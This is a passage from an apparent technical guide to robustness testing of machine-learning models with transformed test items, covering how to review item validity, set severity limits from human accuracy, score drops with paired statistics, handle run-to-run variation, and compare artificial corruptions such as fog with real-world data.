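| Gemma 3 27B | 96% | 62% | 68% |

The models' outputs were similarly fluent, so checking fluency alone would not have shown which models preserved the meaning. Choosing the largest model would not have helped either, since it changed the meaning most often.

A thorough review can remove a large part of a test. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) studied how wording affects language models' recall of facts. Two of the researchers checked 690 items without seeing any model's answers and accepted 462. Each accepted item needed a correct and stable answer, a clear question, two faithful paraphrases and wrong options that were actually wrong, so not every rejection was due to a bad paraphrase. The two reviewers still missed some errors, and a later check corrected the labels on five accepted items.

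How a tester should present an item to reviewers depends on what they are checking. If they are judging whether a fogged sign is readable, the tester should show only the fogged copy, because a reviewer who has just seen the clear stop sign will recognise it even in very thick fog. Reviewers need both versions to judge whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning. Morris and colleagues warn against asking whether the two are "similar", since people may say yes to texts that differ by one crucial word.

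It also helps to include some deliberately bad items. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests language models on altered prompts, had three experts rate 35 items for each benchmark and kind of change, with poor paraphrases mixed in so that reviewers would use the bottom of the scale. GPT-4o rated the paraphrases too, and its scores differed from the average human rating by 0.244 points on a five-point scale. This small difference is weaker evidence of GPT-4o's reliability than it seems, because the vast majority of the altered items were good, so a judge that gave nearly everything full marks could also come close.

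People are less reliable on whether an item could occur in the scenario. One test is to mix real and altered items and ask people to tell them apart. Judges identified TextFooler's texts with 69.2% accuracy and the texts from the stricter version with 58.8%. Guessing would give 50%. But a fogged photograph that people mistake for a real one may still contain traces of the fog program that affect a classifier, and reviewers who know nothing about roads may not notice that fog in a tunnel is unrealistic.

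### Setting the highest severity from human accuracy

Merlo and colleagues chose their range of rotations by looking at the pictures themselves. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, measured the limit with about 2,000 participants. For each of eight transformations, they did the following:

1. Make 1,000 altered photographs with strengths from the whole possible range.
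2. Show each photograph for a fifth of a second and ask whether it contains a car. Five people judge each one, and nobody sees two versions of the same photograph.
3. Score how much of the original's visible information each altered version has lost, from 0 for no loss to 1.
4. Sort the photographs by this score and find the point at which people's accuracy falls significantly below their accuracy on the originals.

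For frost, the human limit was 0.84 on ImageNet but 0.61 on CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, so a limit from one dataset can't be reused for another. The severities in ImageNet-C exceeded the human limit for brightness but stayed below it for frost, Gaussian noise and defocus blur. Hu and colleagues then required models to be as accurate on images transformed within the human limits as on the originals. None of the 13 models met this requirement with 95% confidence, although those tested on ImageNet fell short by about half a percentage point or less.

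If statistical significance sets the limit on corruption strength, a smaller study will allow stronger corruption, because with fewer participants a drop in human accuracy has to be larger to be significant. It is better to decide beforehand how many percentage points of drop are acceptable. The task given to participants should also match the model's intended use. For example, spotting a car is easier than reading a speed limit, but a driver has more than a fifth of a second to read the sign.

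For the fogged signs, the tester could group the pictures by how much of the sign's contrast remains. Suppose people got these results, which are invented, and the tester had decided to accept a loss of at most three points.

| Contrast left | Signs that people read correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% (clear) | 99% |
| 20 to 40% | 98% |
| 10 to 20% | 96% |
| 5 to 10% | 83% |
| Under 5% | 35% |

The limit is then 10% contrast. In the optical model of fog, the contrast left is $e^{-bd}$ at distance $d$, and the visibility is $V = 2.996/b$. The condition $e^{-bd} \ge 0.10$ therefore becomes

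$$d \;\le\; \frac{\ln 10}{b} \;=\; 0.77\,V.$$

The tester keeps signs up to 115 metres away when visibility is 150 metres, and up to 38 metres away when it is 50 metres. Small signs may need a stricter limit. The score then covers only signs that people could read, which are nearer on average than those in the source set.

The pictures beyond the limit can still be useful, because a car should not guess what an unreadable sign says. The tester can put them in a separate set where the correct response is to *abstain* by reporting that the sign can't be read. *RefusalBench* (2025) does this for language models that answer questions from a supplied text. It alters the question or the text at three intensities. The model should still answer at the lowest intensity and refuse at the other two.

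An abstention set must also include readable signs, since a system that always abstained would otherwise get a perfect score. A person's failure to read a sign doesn't prove that the information is gone, because a camera may record differences in brightness that people overlook. A classifier that reliably reads signs at 7% contrast therefore deserves credit. The safest pictures for testing abstention are those in which the sign's contrast is less than one brightness level, because nothing is left to read.

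### An audit of the fogged signs

Reviewing all 1,000 fogged photographs may cost too much, so suppose the tester draws 300 at random and reviewers find six unreadable. That is 2%, but the share in the whole set could be somewhat different. For small counts, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

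With $\hat p = 0.02$, $n = 300$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 4.3%.

If 2% of the 1,000 photographs are invalid, as estimated, then 20 are invalid and 980 are valid. The classifier got 860 of the 1,000 right. If it got all 20 invalid photographs wrong, its accuracy on the valid ones is 860/980, or 87.8%. If it got all 20 right, its accuracy on the valid ones is 840/980, or 85.7%. At the upper end of the interval, with 43 invalid photographs, the range widens to 85.4% to 89.9%.

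Once the reviewers have finished, the tester can narrow this by looking up the classifier's answers on the six unreadable signs. If it misread five of them, then about 17 of the 20 invalid photographs were probably errors, and the accuracy on the valid ones is about 87.4%. This correction is rough because it is based on only six signs.

A sample can contain no invalid items even when the full dataset has some. If a share $p$ of the items is invalid, the chance that a sample of $n$ contains none is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the largest plausible share if the sample contains no invalid items, which is 1% for 300 items, 8% for 35 and 26% for ten. Brittlebench checked 35 items for each benchmark and kind of change, and RefusalBench had one expert check ten for each combination of alteration and intensity. Samples of that size can reveal that a transformation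 is badly broken, but they are too small to show that any single transformation produces almost no invalid items.

### When reviewers disagree

Suppose two reviewers each look at the 300 photographs and each call six unreadable. If they never pick the same photograph, they still agree on 288 of the 300, or 96%, because most of the signs are easy to read. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

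where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Here $p_e = 0.98^2 + 0.02^2 = 0.961$, so kappa is about zero. If the reviewers had four of their six photographs in common, the raw agreement would rise only to 98.7%, but kappa would rise to 0.66. Brittlebench reports a raw agreement of 0.892 and a kappa, weighted by the size of the disagreements, of 0.714.

Riccio and Tonella discarded images on which their two reviewers disagreed. They removed between 24% and 32% of each generator's house numbers, and ten of Sinvad's 20 pizza pictures. Both reviewers judged six of the remaining ten pictures valid, which they report as 60%. But they define a valid image as one that a person can label with confidence, so disagreement is evidence that an image is invalid. Counting six valid pictures out of the original 20, or 30%, would be just as fair a summary.

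A third reviewer can settle disagreements caused by carelessness. But when reviewers disagree because the sign is barely readable, a majority vote hides the uncertainty, so the tester can instead report accuracy with and without the disputed items.

### Discarding items after seeing the model's answers

Reviewing only the model's failures means checking fewer items, and the invalid ones tend to be among them. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) used metamorphic relations to run about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. About 18% of the tests failed. The researchers read more than 900 of these failures and judged 62% to be genuine. The most common cause of false alarms was a faulty transformation, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026),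 a later account of the same experiment, reports that the rate of genuine failures is comparable to that in similar tests of older language software.

Repeating the tests doesn't filter out these false alarms. When Cho and colleagues ran failed tests ten times in all, 46% of those with a faulty transformation failed every time, compared with 21% of the genuine failures. A tester who kept only the tests that failed every time would therefore keep a larger share of the invalid items than of the genuine failures.

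Reading the failures is the right way to compile a list of bugs, but the share of invalid items among them doesn't estimate the share in the whole test. *DILLEMA* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used language and image models to edit photographs, for instance by changing the colour of a bird. Reviewers found 99.7% of 300 randomly chosen pictures valid, but only 82.7% of those that the classifier ResNet18 had misclassified. One would expect invalid pictures to be more common among the failures, but these figures are inconsistent. ResNet18 misclassified 53% of the edited pictures, and if 17.3% of those were invalid, then at least 9% of all the edited pictures were invalid, compared with 0.3% in the random sample.

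Removing invalid items only from the failures also inflates the score. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 reworded questions are invalid, and that a model is marked correct on half of the valid questions and half of the invalid ones. Its accuracy on the valid questions is 400/800, or 50%. If reviewers read only the 500 failures and discard the 100 invalid ones among them, the score becomes 500/900, or 56%, because the 100 invalid questions marked correct are still in the test. If reviewers do this for only one of two models being compared, that model gets an unearned advantage.

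To avoid this, reviewers should check a random sample or the whole set without seeing any model's answers, and the tester should then remove the same items for every model. If the failures need closer attention, the tester can mix them with a random sample of the successes, have reviewers judge both in the same way, and scale up the number of invalid items found among the successes. For example, if reviewers check all 140 misread signs and 160 of the 860 correctly read ones, each unreadable sign among the 160 represents about five among the 860.

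## Scoring a model on source and transformed items

An accuracy of 86% doesn't show which signs the classifier read correctly in the clear photograph but misread in the fogged one. To find them, the tester can sort the 1,000 pairs by whether the classifier read each photograph correctly. Suppose the result is as follows (the numbers are still invented).

| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
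| Right when clear | 850 | 100 | 950 |
| Wrong when clear | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 860 | 140 | 1,000 |

The usual scores use different cells of this table.

| Score | Road signs | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on transformed items | 860/1,000 = 86% | How often the model is right under the condition |
| Absolute drop | 95% − 86% = 9 points | The net loss of right answers |
| Relative drop | 9/95 = 9.5% | The same loss as a share of the right answers on source items |
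| Results that change | (100 + 10)/1,000 = 11% | How many items the condition affects, in either direction |
| Right in every version | 850/1,000 = 85% | How many items the model gets right with and without the condition |
| Worst scenario | The lowest accuracy in any scenario tested | How bad things can get |

### How these scores can mislead

Accuracy in fog matters most to people who drive in it, but it reflects both the effect of fog and the classifier's general weaknesses. The classifier misread 40 of the 140 signs in clear weather too, so even a perfect fog-removing filter would probably not help with those.

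The drop leaves out these 40 signs, but it also subtracts gains from losses, so it can be small even if many results change. The ten gains in the example don't prove that fog helps. The fog may have hidden a distracting background, or the classifier's top scores may have been so close that any small change could switch its answer.

Researchers count changed answers in several ways. In the example, 11% of the results change between right and wrong. The model may also have given a different wrong answer for some of the 40 signs in the last cell, so between 11% and 15% of all answers change. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026), which tests arithmetic problems with new names or reformatted numbers, counts only changes from right to wrong, which would be 10% in the example. That count ignores gains, so it can be well above zero for an edit that makes the problems no harder on average.

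The share of items right in every version has a simple formula. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the model gets version $j$ of item $i$ right and 0 otherwise. With $m$ items and $n$ versions of each, the score is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\prod_{j=1}^{n} c_{ij}.$$

A single error makes the product zero, so the score can't rise as the tester adds versions. If a classifier had an independent 95% chance of reading each version correctly, it would read every version correctly for about 90% of the signs with two versions per sign, but for about 20% with 31. Two scores are comparable only if they use the same versions.

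Even then, models with equal scores can behave differently. Liao, Zhang and Chen (2021), in *ML4ML*, rotated pictures in one-degree steps from −15° to 15°. They found twelve classifiers that all scored about 66.5% on this measure, but charts of how the classifiers' outputs changed between angles looked very different. Three machine-learning professionals studied the charts and judged by majority vote that five of the classifiers were insensitive to rotation and seven were not. These votes don't show that the seven would do worse in use.

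*Invariance Testing For Machine Learning Models* (Liao, 2024) gives a simpler reason to look beyond average accuracy. A model may handle rotations below 10° well but fail beyond that. Its average accuracy is then poor, even though the model would be adequate for a camera that never tilts more than 5°. Plotting accuracy against severity shows this.

The worst-scenario score also depends on how many scenarios the tester tries. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 90% in each of ten scenarios, and the tester uses a different set of 200 items for each. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 87% on average, just by chance. Running the apparent worst scenario again on new source items shows whether it really is harder than the others.

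### When the worse model has the smaller drop

Compare the road-sign classifier with a second invented one.

| | Clear | Fog | Absolute drop | Relative drop | Growth in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 95% | 86% | 9 points | 9.5% | 2.8 times |
| Second classifier | 80% | 78% | 2 points | 2.5% | 1.1 times |

The second classifier scores better on all three measures of change, but it misclassifies 22% of signs in fog, compared with 14% for the first.

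The drop helps developers decide what to repair. Making the second classifier immune to fog would gain only two points, so its developers should work on reading signs in general. A buyer choosing between the classifiers needs the two accuracies.

### The mean corruption error of ImageNet-C

ImageNet-C gives a classifier 75 error rates, for 15 corruptions at five severities, and Hendrycks and Dietterich combine them into one number. Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. They add the errors over the severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

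$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, in percent. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate compensates for differences in difficulty between corruptions. AlexNet gets 81.9% of the foggy images wrong on average, but only 56.5% of the brightened ones. The division therefore gives each point of error more weight when the corruption is easier for AlexNet. If a classifier's error rate falls by ten percentage points, its ratio falls by 12 points for fog and 18 for brightness.

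Hendrycks and Dietterich say that any baseline will work, but the choice can change which of two similar models scores better. Suppose one classifier gets 48% of foggy and 36% of brightened images wrong, and another gets 55% and 30% wrong. The first has the lower average error, 42.0% against 42.5%. But if each error is divided by AlexNet's error on the same kind of image before averaging, the second has the lower score, 60.1% against 61.2%.

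The relative form subtracts each classifier's error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c} - E^f_{\text{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c} - E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{\text{clean}}\big)}.$$

The average over the corruptions is the *relative mCE*. ResNet-50, a later and much more accurate classifier, has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105.0, so it is less robust than AlexNet by the second measure. For example, JPEG compression raises AlexNet's error by 17 points, from 43.5% to 60.7%, and ResNet-50's by 23 points, from 23.9% to about 47%. ResNet-50 still classifies far more of the compressed pictures correctly.

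Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude from such results that robustness in itself barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, which fairly describes the drops in accuracy. But ResNet-50 makes fewer errors than AlexNet under all 15 corruptions, so robustness is not a reason to choose AlexNet.

Relative mCE is also sensitive to small denominators. SqueezeNet, a compact classifier, has a relative mCE of 117.9. Its value for JPEG compression alone is 229, partly because the denominator, AlexNet's loss on that corruption, is small. Without JPEG compression, SqueezeNet's average would be about 110.

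### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Some scores don't use the correct answers at all. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) takes $k$ paraphrases of a question $x$, collects the model's answers $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and computes the share that the most common answer receives:

$$\mathrm{PC@}k(x) = \frac{\max_a \,\big|\{\,i : a_i = a\,\}\big|}{k}.$$

If four of five answers are "stop" and one is "give way", the value is 0.8, whatever the sign was. According to the paper, this measures how consistent the model's answers are, not whether they are correct.

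Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, each in five wordings. One model gives the same answer to all five wordings of every question, but is wrong on 300 questions. Another gets every question right in four wordings and wrong in the fifth. The first model has a consistency of 100% and an accuracy of 70%, while the second scores 80% on both.

For picture sequences such as those in ImageNet-P, Hendrycks and Dietterich use a *flip probability*. With $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, where $x^{(i)}_j$ is frame $j$ of sequence $i$, it is the share of neighbouring frames that get different answers:

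$$\mathrm{FP} = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j) \ne f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big].$$

When the frames differ only in random noise, they compare each frame with the clean first frame instead, because neighbouring frames are then no more closely related than any other two noisy frames.

An extreme case comes from electricity grids. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026), in *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, tested neural networks that predict how generators should run to meet demand cheaply within the grid's limits. Renumbering the grid's connection points changes nothing physical, so the predictions for each generator should stay the same. They applied 13 such transformations to two trained models and to copies of the same networks with random weights. The trained version's predictions shifted more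 than the random version's in 55 of 60 comparisons for one model and 50 of 58 for the other. The random versions are useless, but they seem consistent because their outputs are nearly constant.

### Using the pairs in the statistics

The tester still has to work out how precise the nine-point drop is. Treating the clear and fogged scores as results from two unrelated sets of photographs would waste information, because signs that are hard to read in clear weather are mostly hard in fog too. It is better to compute one difference per sign:

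1. Subtract the fogged result from the clear one. The difference $d_i$ is 1 for the 100 signs that the classifier lost, −1 for the ten that it gained, and 0 for the other 890.
2. The average difference is (100 − 10)/1,000 = 0.09.
3. The variance of the differences is the average of their squares minus the square of their average, which is 0.110 − 0.0081 = 0.1019.
4. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.1019/1000} = 0.0101$, or about one point.
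5. The 95% interval is 9.0 ± 1.96 × 1.01, or about 7.0 to 11.0 points.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formula, which also works for partial credit:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i - \bar d\,)^2}.$$

Miller described the paired analysis for two language models answering the same questions, but it applies equally to one model answering two versions of each question. Ignoring the pairs would give an interval of 6.5 to 11.5 points. To get an interval as narrow as the paired one, the tester would then need about 1,650 clear photographs and 1,650 unrelated foggy ones.

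*McNemar's test* asks whether the drop could be due to chance. The 850 signs that the classifier always read and the 40 it never read carry no information about the direction of the change. If fog made no difference on average, the other 110 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With $b$ losses and $c$ gains, the statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(100-10)^2}{100+10} = 73.6.$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. When fewer than about 25 results change, the tester should calculate the exact coin-toss probability instead. For a condition like fog, the interval is more useful than the test, because fog was already expected to make some difference.

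Pairs also help the tester compare the drops of two models. For each sign, the tester subtracts the second model's difference from the first model's, then applies the same formula to the 1,000 results. This is better than checking whether one drop is significant and the other isn't, because drops of 2.1 and 1.9 points can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold even though they are nearly equal.

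### Why five versions are not five items

Suppose the tester now fogs each photograph at five densities, which gives 5,000 pictures, and the average accuracy is again 86%. The 5,000 results are not independent, because a sign half hidden by a branch is hard to read at every density, so its five results mostly repeat the same information. Treating them as independent would give a standard error of 0.49 points, which is too small.

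If any two results for the same sign have a correlation of $\rho$, and each sign has $k$ versions, the variance is larger than the simple formula suggests by a factor of

$$1 + (k-1)\rho.$$

With a correlation of 0.6 and five versions, the factor is 3.4. The standard error rises to 0.90 points, and the 5,000 pictures are equivalent to about 1,470 independent ones. If the correlation were 1, they would be equivalent to 1,000.

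Miller found an effect of this kind in MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems, each given in ten languages. MGSM is in effect a test transformed by translation. The simple standard error was 0.86 points and the correct one was 1.62, so the 2,500 items were worth about 700 independent ones. For DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, the correct standard error was three times the simple one.

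The easiest remedy is to reduce each source item to one number before doing any statistics. For the drop, that number is the sign's clear result minus its average result over the five fogged versions. The paired formula then applies to these 1,000 numbers. If signs have different numbers of versions, perhaps because reviewers discarded some, the tester can use a *bootstrap* instead: draw 1,000 source items at random with replacement, keep all the versions of each one drawn, compute the score, and repeat at least a thousand times. The middle 95% of the scores form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also resamples whole questions, because paraphrases of one question aren't independent.

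The source items can form groups too. If a car photographed the same stop sign ten times while approaching it, the unit for the statistics should be the sign, or even the drive.

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair recommend that researchers treat the source case as the independent unit and its variants as repeated measurements. Among other things, they want reports to include:

- the number of source cases and of transformed versions, and the unit used for calculating uncertainty
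- the settings of each transformation and the decision on whether it applies
- the median, the tail and the worst of the discrepancies, alongside ordinary accuracy
- the failures, such as transformations that a model doesn't support, items that failed the validity check and impossible predictions

These rules matter for Peng and Jagadeesan Nair's own study, which compared trained and random networks. Each grid had 117 comparisons, from three source cases, 13 transformations and three random draws of each, but only three independent cases. Three cases can prove that a model violates a requirement, but they give only a rough idea of how large the violations usually are. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair also ask for both absolute and relative values, because a ratio can be huge when its denominator is close to zero.

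### Models that change their answers between runs

The road-sign classifier always gives the same answer for the same picture, but many language models can give different answers to the same input. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing such models, one model's scores on two runs of a test can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) measures this variation in analyses of customer feedback, with the prompt, data and settings fixed.

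Random variation adds uncertainty to the drop in accuracy without biasing it, but it distorts the share of results that change. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, whatever the wording. The drop is zero, but between one original run and one reworded run, the result changes in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of cases. The share of questions answered correctly in every version also falls, to $0.9^5$, or 59%, with five wordings.

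To correct for this, the tester needs to run the source items and the transformed ones several times each. Let $p$ be the chance that the model gets a source item right, and $q$ the chance that it gets the transformed copy right.

1. Two runs of the source item differ with probability $2p(1-p)$.
2. Two runs of the transformed item differ with probability $2q(1-q)$.
3. A run of the source item and a run of the transformed one differ with probability $p(1-q) + q(1-p)$.
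4. Subtracting the average of the first two probabilities from the third leaves

$$p(1-q) + q(1-p) - p(1-p) - q(1-q) = (p-q)^2.$$

If the transformation has no effect, subtracting random variation from the raw disagreement leaves zero. If the transformation lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 60%, the raw disagreement is 42%, of which 33 percentage points are random variation and 9 are due to the transformation.

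*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), for example, ran such a check on models that watch a robot and score its progress on an instruction. It queried the same model ten times on each of 300 pairings of a robot's movements with an instruction. The scores had an average standard deviation of 0.09 between identical calls and 0.52 between paraphrases of the instruction, so random variation can't explain most of the effect of paraphrasing.

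Changes can also cancel when a tester averages them. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) had AI agents carry out whole data analyses five times per condition and used the agreement among runs of the unaltered task as the reference. An alteration can make some pairs of runs agree more than the reference and others less, so the researchers also averaged the absolute values of the changes. Noise alone can make this average positive, so a tester needs to compare it with the same average for unaltered runs.

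More runs per item also make the estimate of the drop more precise, but with diminishing returns. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, four times by half, and six times by five ninths. No number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

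A tester should run the model at the temperature the finished product will use, and deal with random variation by repeating the questions. *Hallucinations Live in Variance* instead recommends removing the variation by setting the temperature to zero, to isolate the effect of wording. Miller advises against this unless people will use the model at that setting. In one of his examples with true-or-false questions, setting the temperature to zero raises the expected score from 67% to 75%, because every answer with a probability above one half becomes certain.

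### Comparing an edit with an ordinary rewording

A model may react to a particular edit only because it reacts to edits of any kind. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, the model changed its answer in 14.1%. The first figure alone would look like evidence that the model is sensitive to gender.

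One proposed baseline is a set of paraphrases that change about the same share of words as the edit under study. Applying this baseline to an earlier medical benchmark left only 5 of 120 tests significant. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about six significant results.

Equal shares don't prove that gender is irrelevant. With 919 questions, the difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points, so the test could have missed a real difference of a few points. The gender swap might also shift answers in one direction, while paraphrases shift them in different directions. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the direction separately. When they did this for another task, guessing people's occupations from short biographies, they found a clear gender bias.

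Counting changed answers also misses shifts in confidence. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer stays the same. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* registers the shift. For the answer probabilities $P$ before and $Q$ after the edit, with average $M = (P+Q)/2$, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \frac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}.$$

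This measure is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 if the two have no answer in common. In the example it is 0.02. Yang and colleagues found that it detects small effects much better than the share of changed answers does. But a small effect that never changes an answer may not matter to users, so the measure shouldn't replace accuracy.

### Testing detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Some systems include a detector that sets aside inputs unlike anything in the training data, for example so that a person can look at them. The detector should set aside a kind of sign that the classifier has never learned, but not a stop sign that is still readable through fog. Transformed items can test whether it wrongly sets aside familiar items, because under the label rule a transformed copy of a familiar item is still familiar.

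Khazaie, Wong and Sabokrou (2022), in *Towards Realistic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built such tests from three collections of small or medium-sized photographs. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose one class, such as planes, as the familiar one, and give the detector only training pictures from that class.
2. Transform the test pictures of that class with 19 corruptions at five severities, or with five other changes such as rotation by 90°, flipping and cropping.
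3. Count the transformed pictures as familiar, along with the originals, and the pictures from the other nine classes as unfamiliar.
4. Measure how well the detector separates the two groups, then repeat with each class in turn and average the results.

The measure is the *AUROC*. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar picture gets a higher unfamiliarity score $u$ than a randomly chosen familiar one:

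$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(u(x_{\text{unfamiliar}}) > u(x_{\text{familiar}})\big).$$

The detectors in the main experiment use a ready-made network to convert each picture into a list of numbers, then measure the distance to the nearest training picture. The results for CIFAR-10 are below, in percent, where guessing gives 50%.

| Network | Original test | With corruptions | With rotation, cropping and so on |
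|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 90.2 | 82.5 | 83.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 89.5 | 70.5 | 68.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 94.9 | 84.6 | 80.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.3 | 92.6 | 93.9 |

On ImageNet-30, which has larger images, ViT-L/16 lost less than 0.1 points. The losses are therefore not inevitable for this kind of detector.

Khazaie and colleagues also define a *Generalizability Score*, the AUROC on the transformed test minus the AUROC on the original one. Like other measures of a drop, it can favor a worse detector, since one that guesses gets 50% on both tests and a perfect score of zero. Their own repair method, which rescales each vector to the same length, raised ResNet-50's AUROC from 90.2% to 95.0% on the original test and from 82.5% to 84.1% with corruptions. Its Generalizability Score still got worse, from −7.7 to −10.9, because the AUROC rose more on the original test.

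In a smaller experiment, they rotated pictures of planes by 90° and tested four published detectors. One of them, CSI, fell from 89.8% to 52.1%, barely better than guessing. CSI's training helps explain the drop, because it teaches the detector to treat altered copies of familiar pictures as unfamiliar. Whether this sensitivity to rotation is a fault depends on the use. A detector for screws on a conveyor belt should ignore rotation because the screws lie at every angle, but a detector for road scenes should report a car lying on its side.

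The design also transforms only the familiar pictures and leaves the unfamiliar ones clean, whereas real fog would affect both. If fog raised every unfamiliarity score by the same amount, a detector would separate known from unknown signs in real fog as well as it does in clear conditions, but it would do poorly on this test.

With a threshold chosen in clear weather, such a detector would still set aside far too many foggy signs. A tester should therefore fog both groups and report the AUROC on the fogged signs, along with the share of readable, familiar signs that the detector sets aside at the finished system's threshold.

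## Comparing results with data from the real condition

The road-sign classifier gets 86% of the artificially fogged photographs right. Photographs of signs in real fog can test this result, but they can confirm or refute three different claims:

- *Same accuracy*: the classifier also gets about 86% right in real fog.
- *Same ranking*: a classifier that beats another in artificial fog also beats it in real fog.
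- *Same kinds of failure*: the classifier misreads the same sorts of signs in both.

If artificial fog lowers every classifier's accuracy by ten points more than real fog does, the test ranks the classifiers correctly but underestimates their accuracy in real fog. A classifier could also score 86% in both kinds of fog but fail on different signs, for example if real fog mainly hides distant signs and the artificial fog mainly hides pale ones. The test would then estimate its accuracy correctly, but its developers would work on recognizing pale signs when distant signs cause most of its errors in real fog.

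### Four face-recognition systems on edited and real photographs

Zhu and colleagues made such a comparison in 2018 with the face-recognition systems Tencent, Baidu, Face++ and SeetaFace. Each system rated, from 0 to 100, how similar each of 2,600 edited faces (13 edits of each of 200 photographs) was to its original. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues drew 2,600 real photographs, 13 for each of 200 people, from PubFig, a collection with large differences in pose, lighting and expression. These are the average similarity scores for pictures of the same person.

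| System | Edited photographs | Real photographs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 99.70 | 96.38 | 3.32 |
| Baidu | 94.75 | 84.50 | 10.25 |
| Face++ | 93.03 | 86.81 | 6.22 |
| SeetaFace | 80.32 | 63.57 | 16.75 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the results on edited photographs are valid because the scores have a correlation of 0.99 with those on real photographs. But a correlation can be close to 1 even when the scores and rankings are wrong. Every system's score on the edited photographs is off by 3 to 17 points, and Baidu scores higher than Face++ on them but lower on the real ones. The correlation is also very uncertain with only four systems, since the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to almost 1.

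Even a perfect correlation might provide little information about the software. Both photographs in each pair show the same person, so a system that tends to give high scores does well on both sets. If two vendors sell identical software but one rescales its scores so that they all lie closer to 100, that vendor ranks first on both edited and real photographs. This is another reason to include pairs of different people, as in the passport-gate test, and to count wrong decisions.

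The experiment also used the systems under test to decide whether the edits were valid. Zhu and colleagues reasoned that the edited faces must be close to real ones because the average scores were high. But SeetaFace gave an average of only 68 to faces with bushier eyebrows, compared with 90 to faces with brown hair. Either SeetaFace relies too much on eyebrows or the edit changes the face too much, and we can't tell which from SeetaFace's own scores. People who don't know the scores would have to judge the pictures.

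The photographs of real glasses show different people from the edited photographs and were taken in uncontrolled conditions, so comparing the two sets can't show whether drawn-on glasses have the same effect as real ones. Testing that would require photographing the same people with and without glasses.

In the experiment, SeetaFace often failed on edited images in a way that hardly occurred with real photographs. It returned no score for 143 edited images but only 8 real ones. Systems returned no score when they found no face or the connection timed out, but SeetaFace ran on a local computer, so the connection can't explain the difference. The editing program probably produced some faces that SeetaFace couldn't detect. The averages leave out all cases without a score.

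### Better models tend to be better everywhere

A model that recognises more objects in ordinary photographs usually recognises more in unusual ones too, so scores on almost any two tests tend to rise together, whether or not one test imitates the other. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) dealt with this problem when they compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

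They fitted a curve to the results of 78 models that had no special training for robustness. For any accuracy on the ordinary test set, the curve $\beta$ gives the accuracy to expect on the changed one. The *effective robustness* of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that expectation:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{changed}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ordinary}}(f)\big).$$

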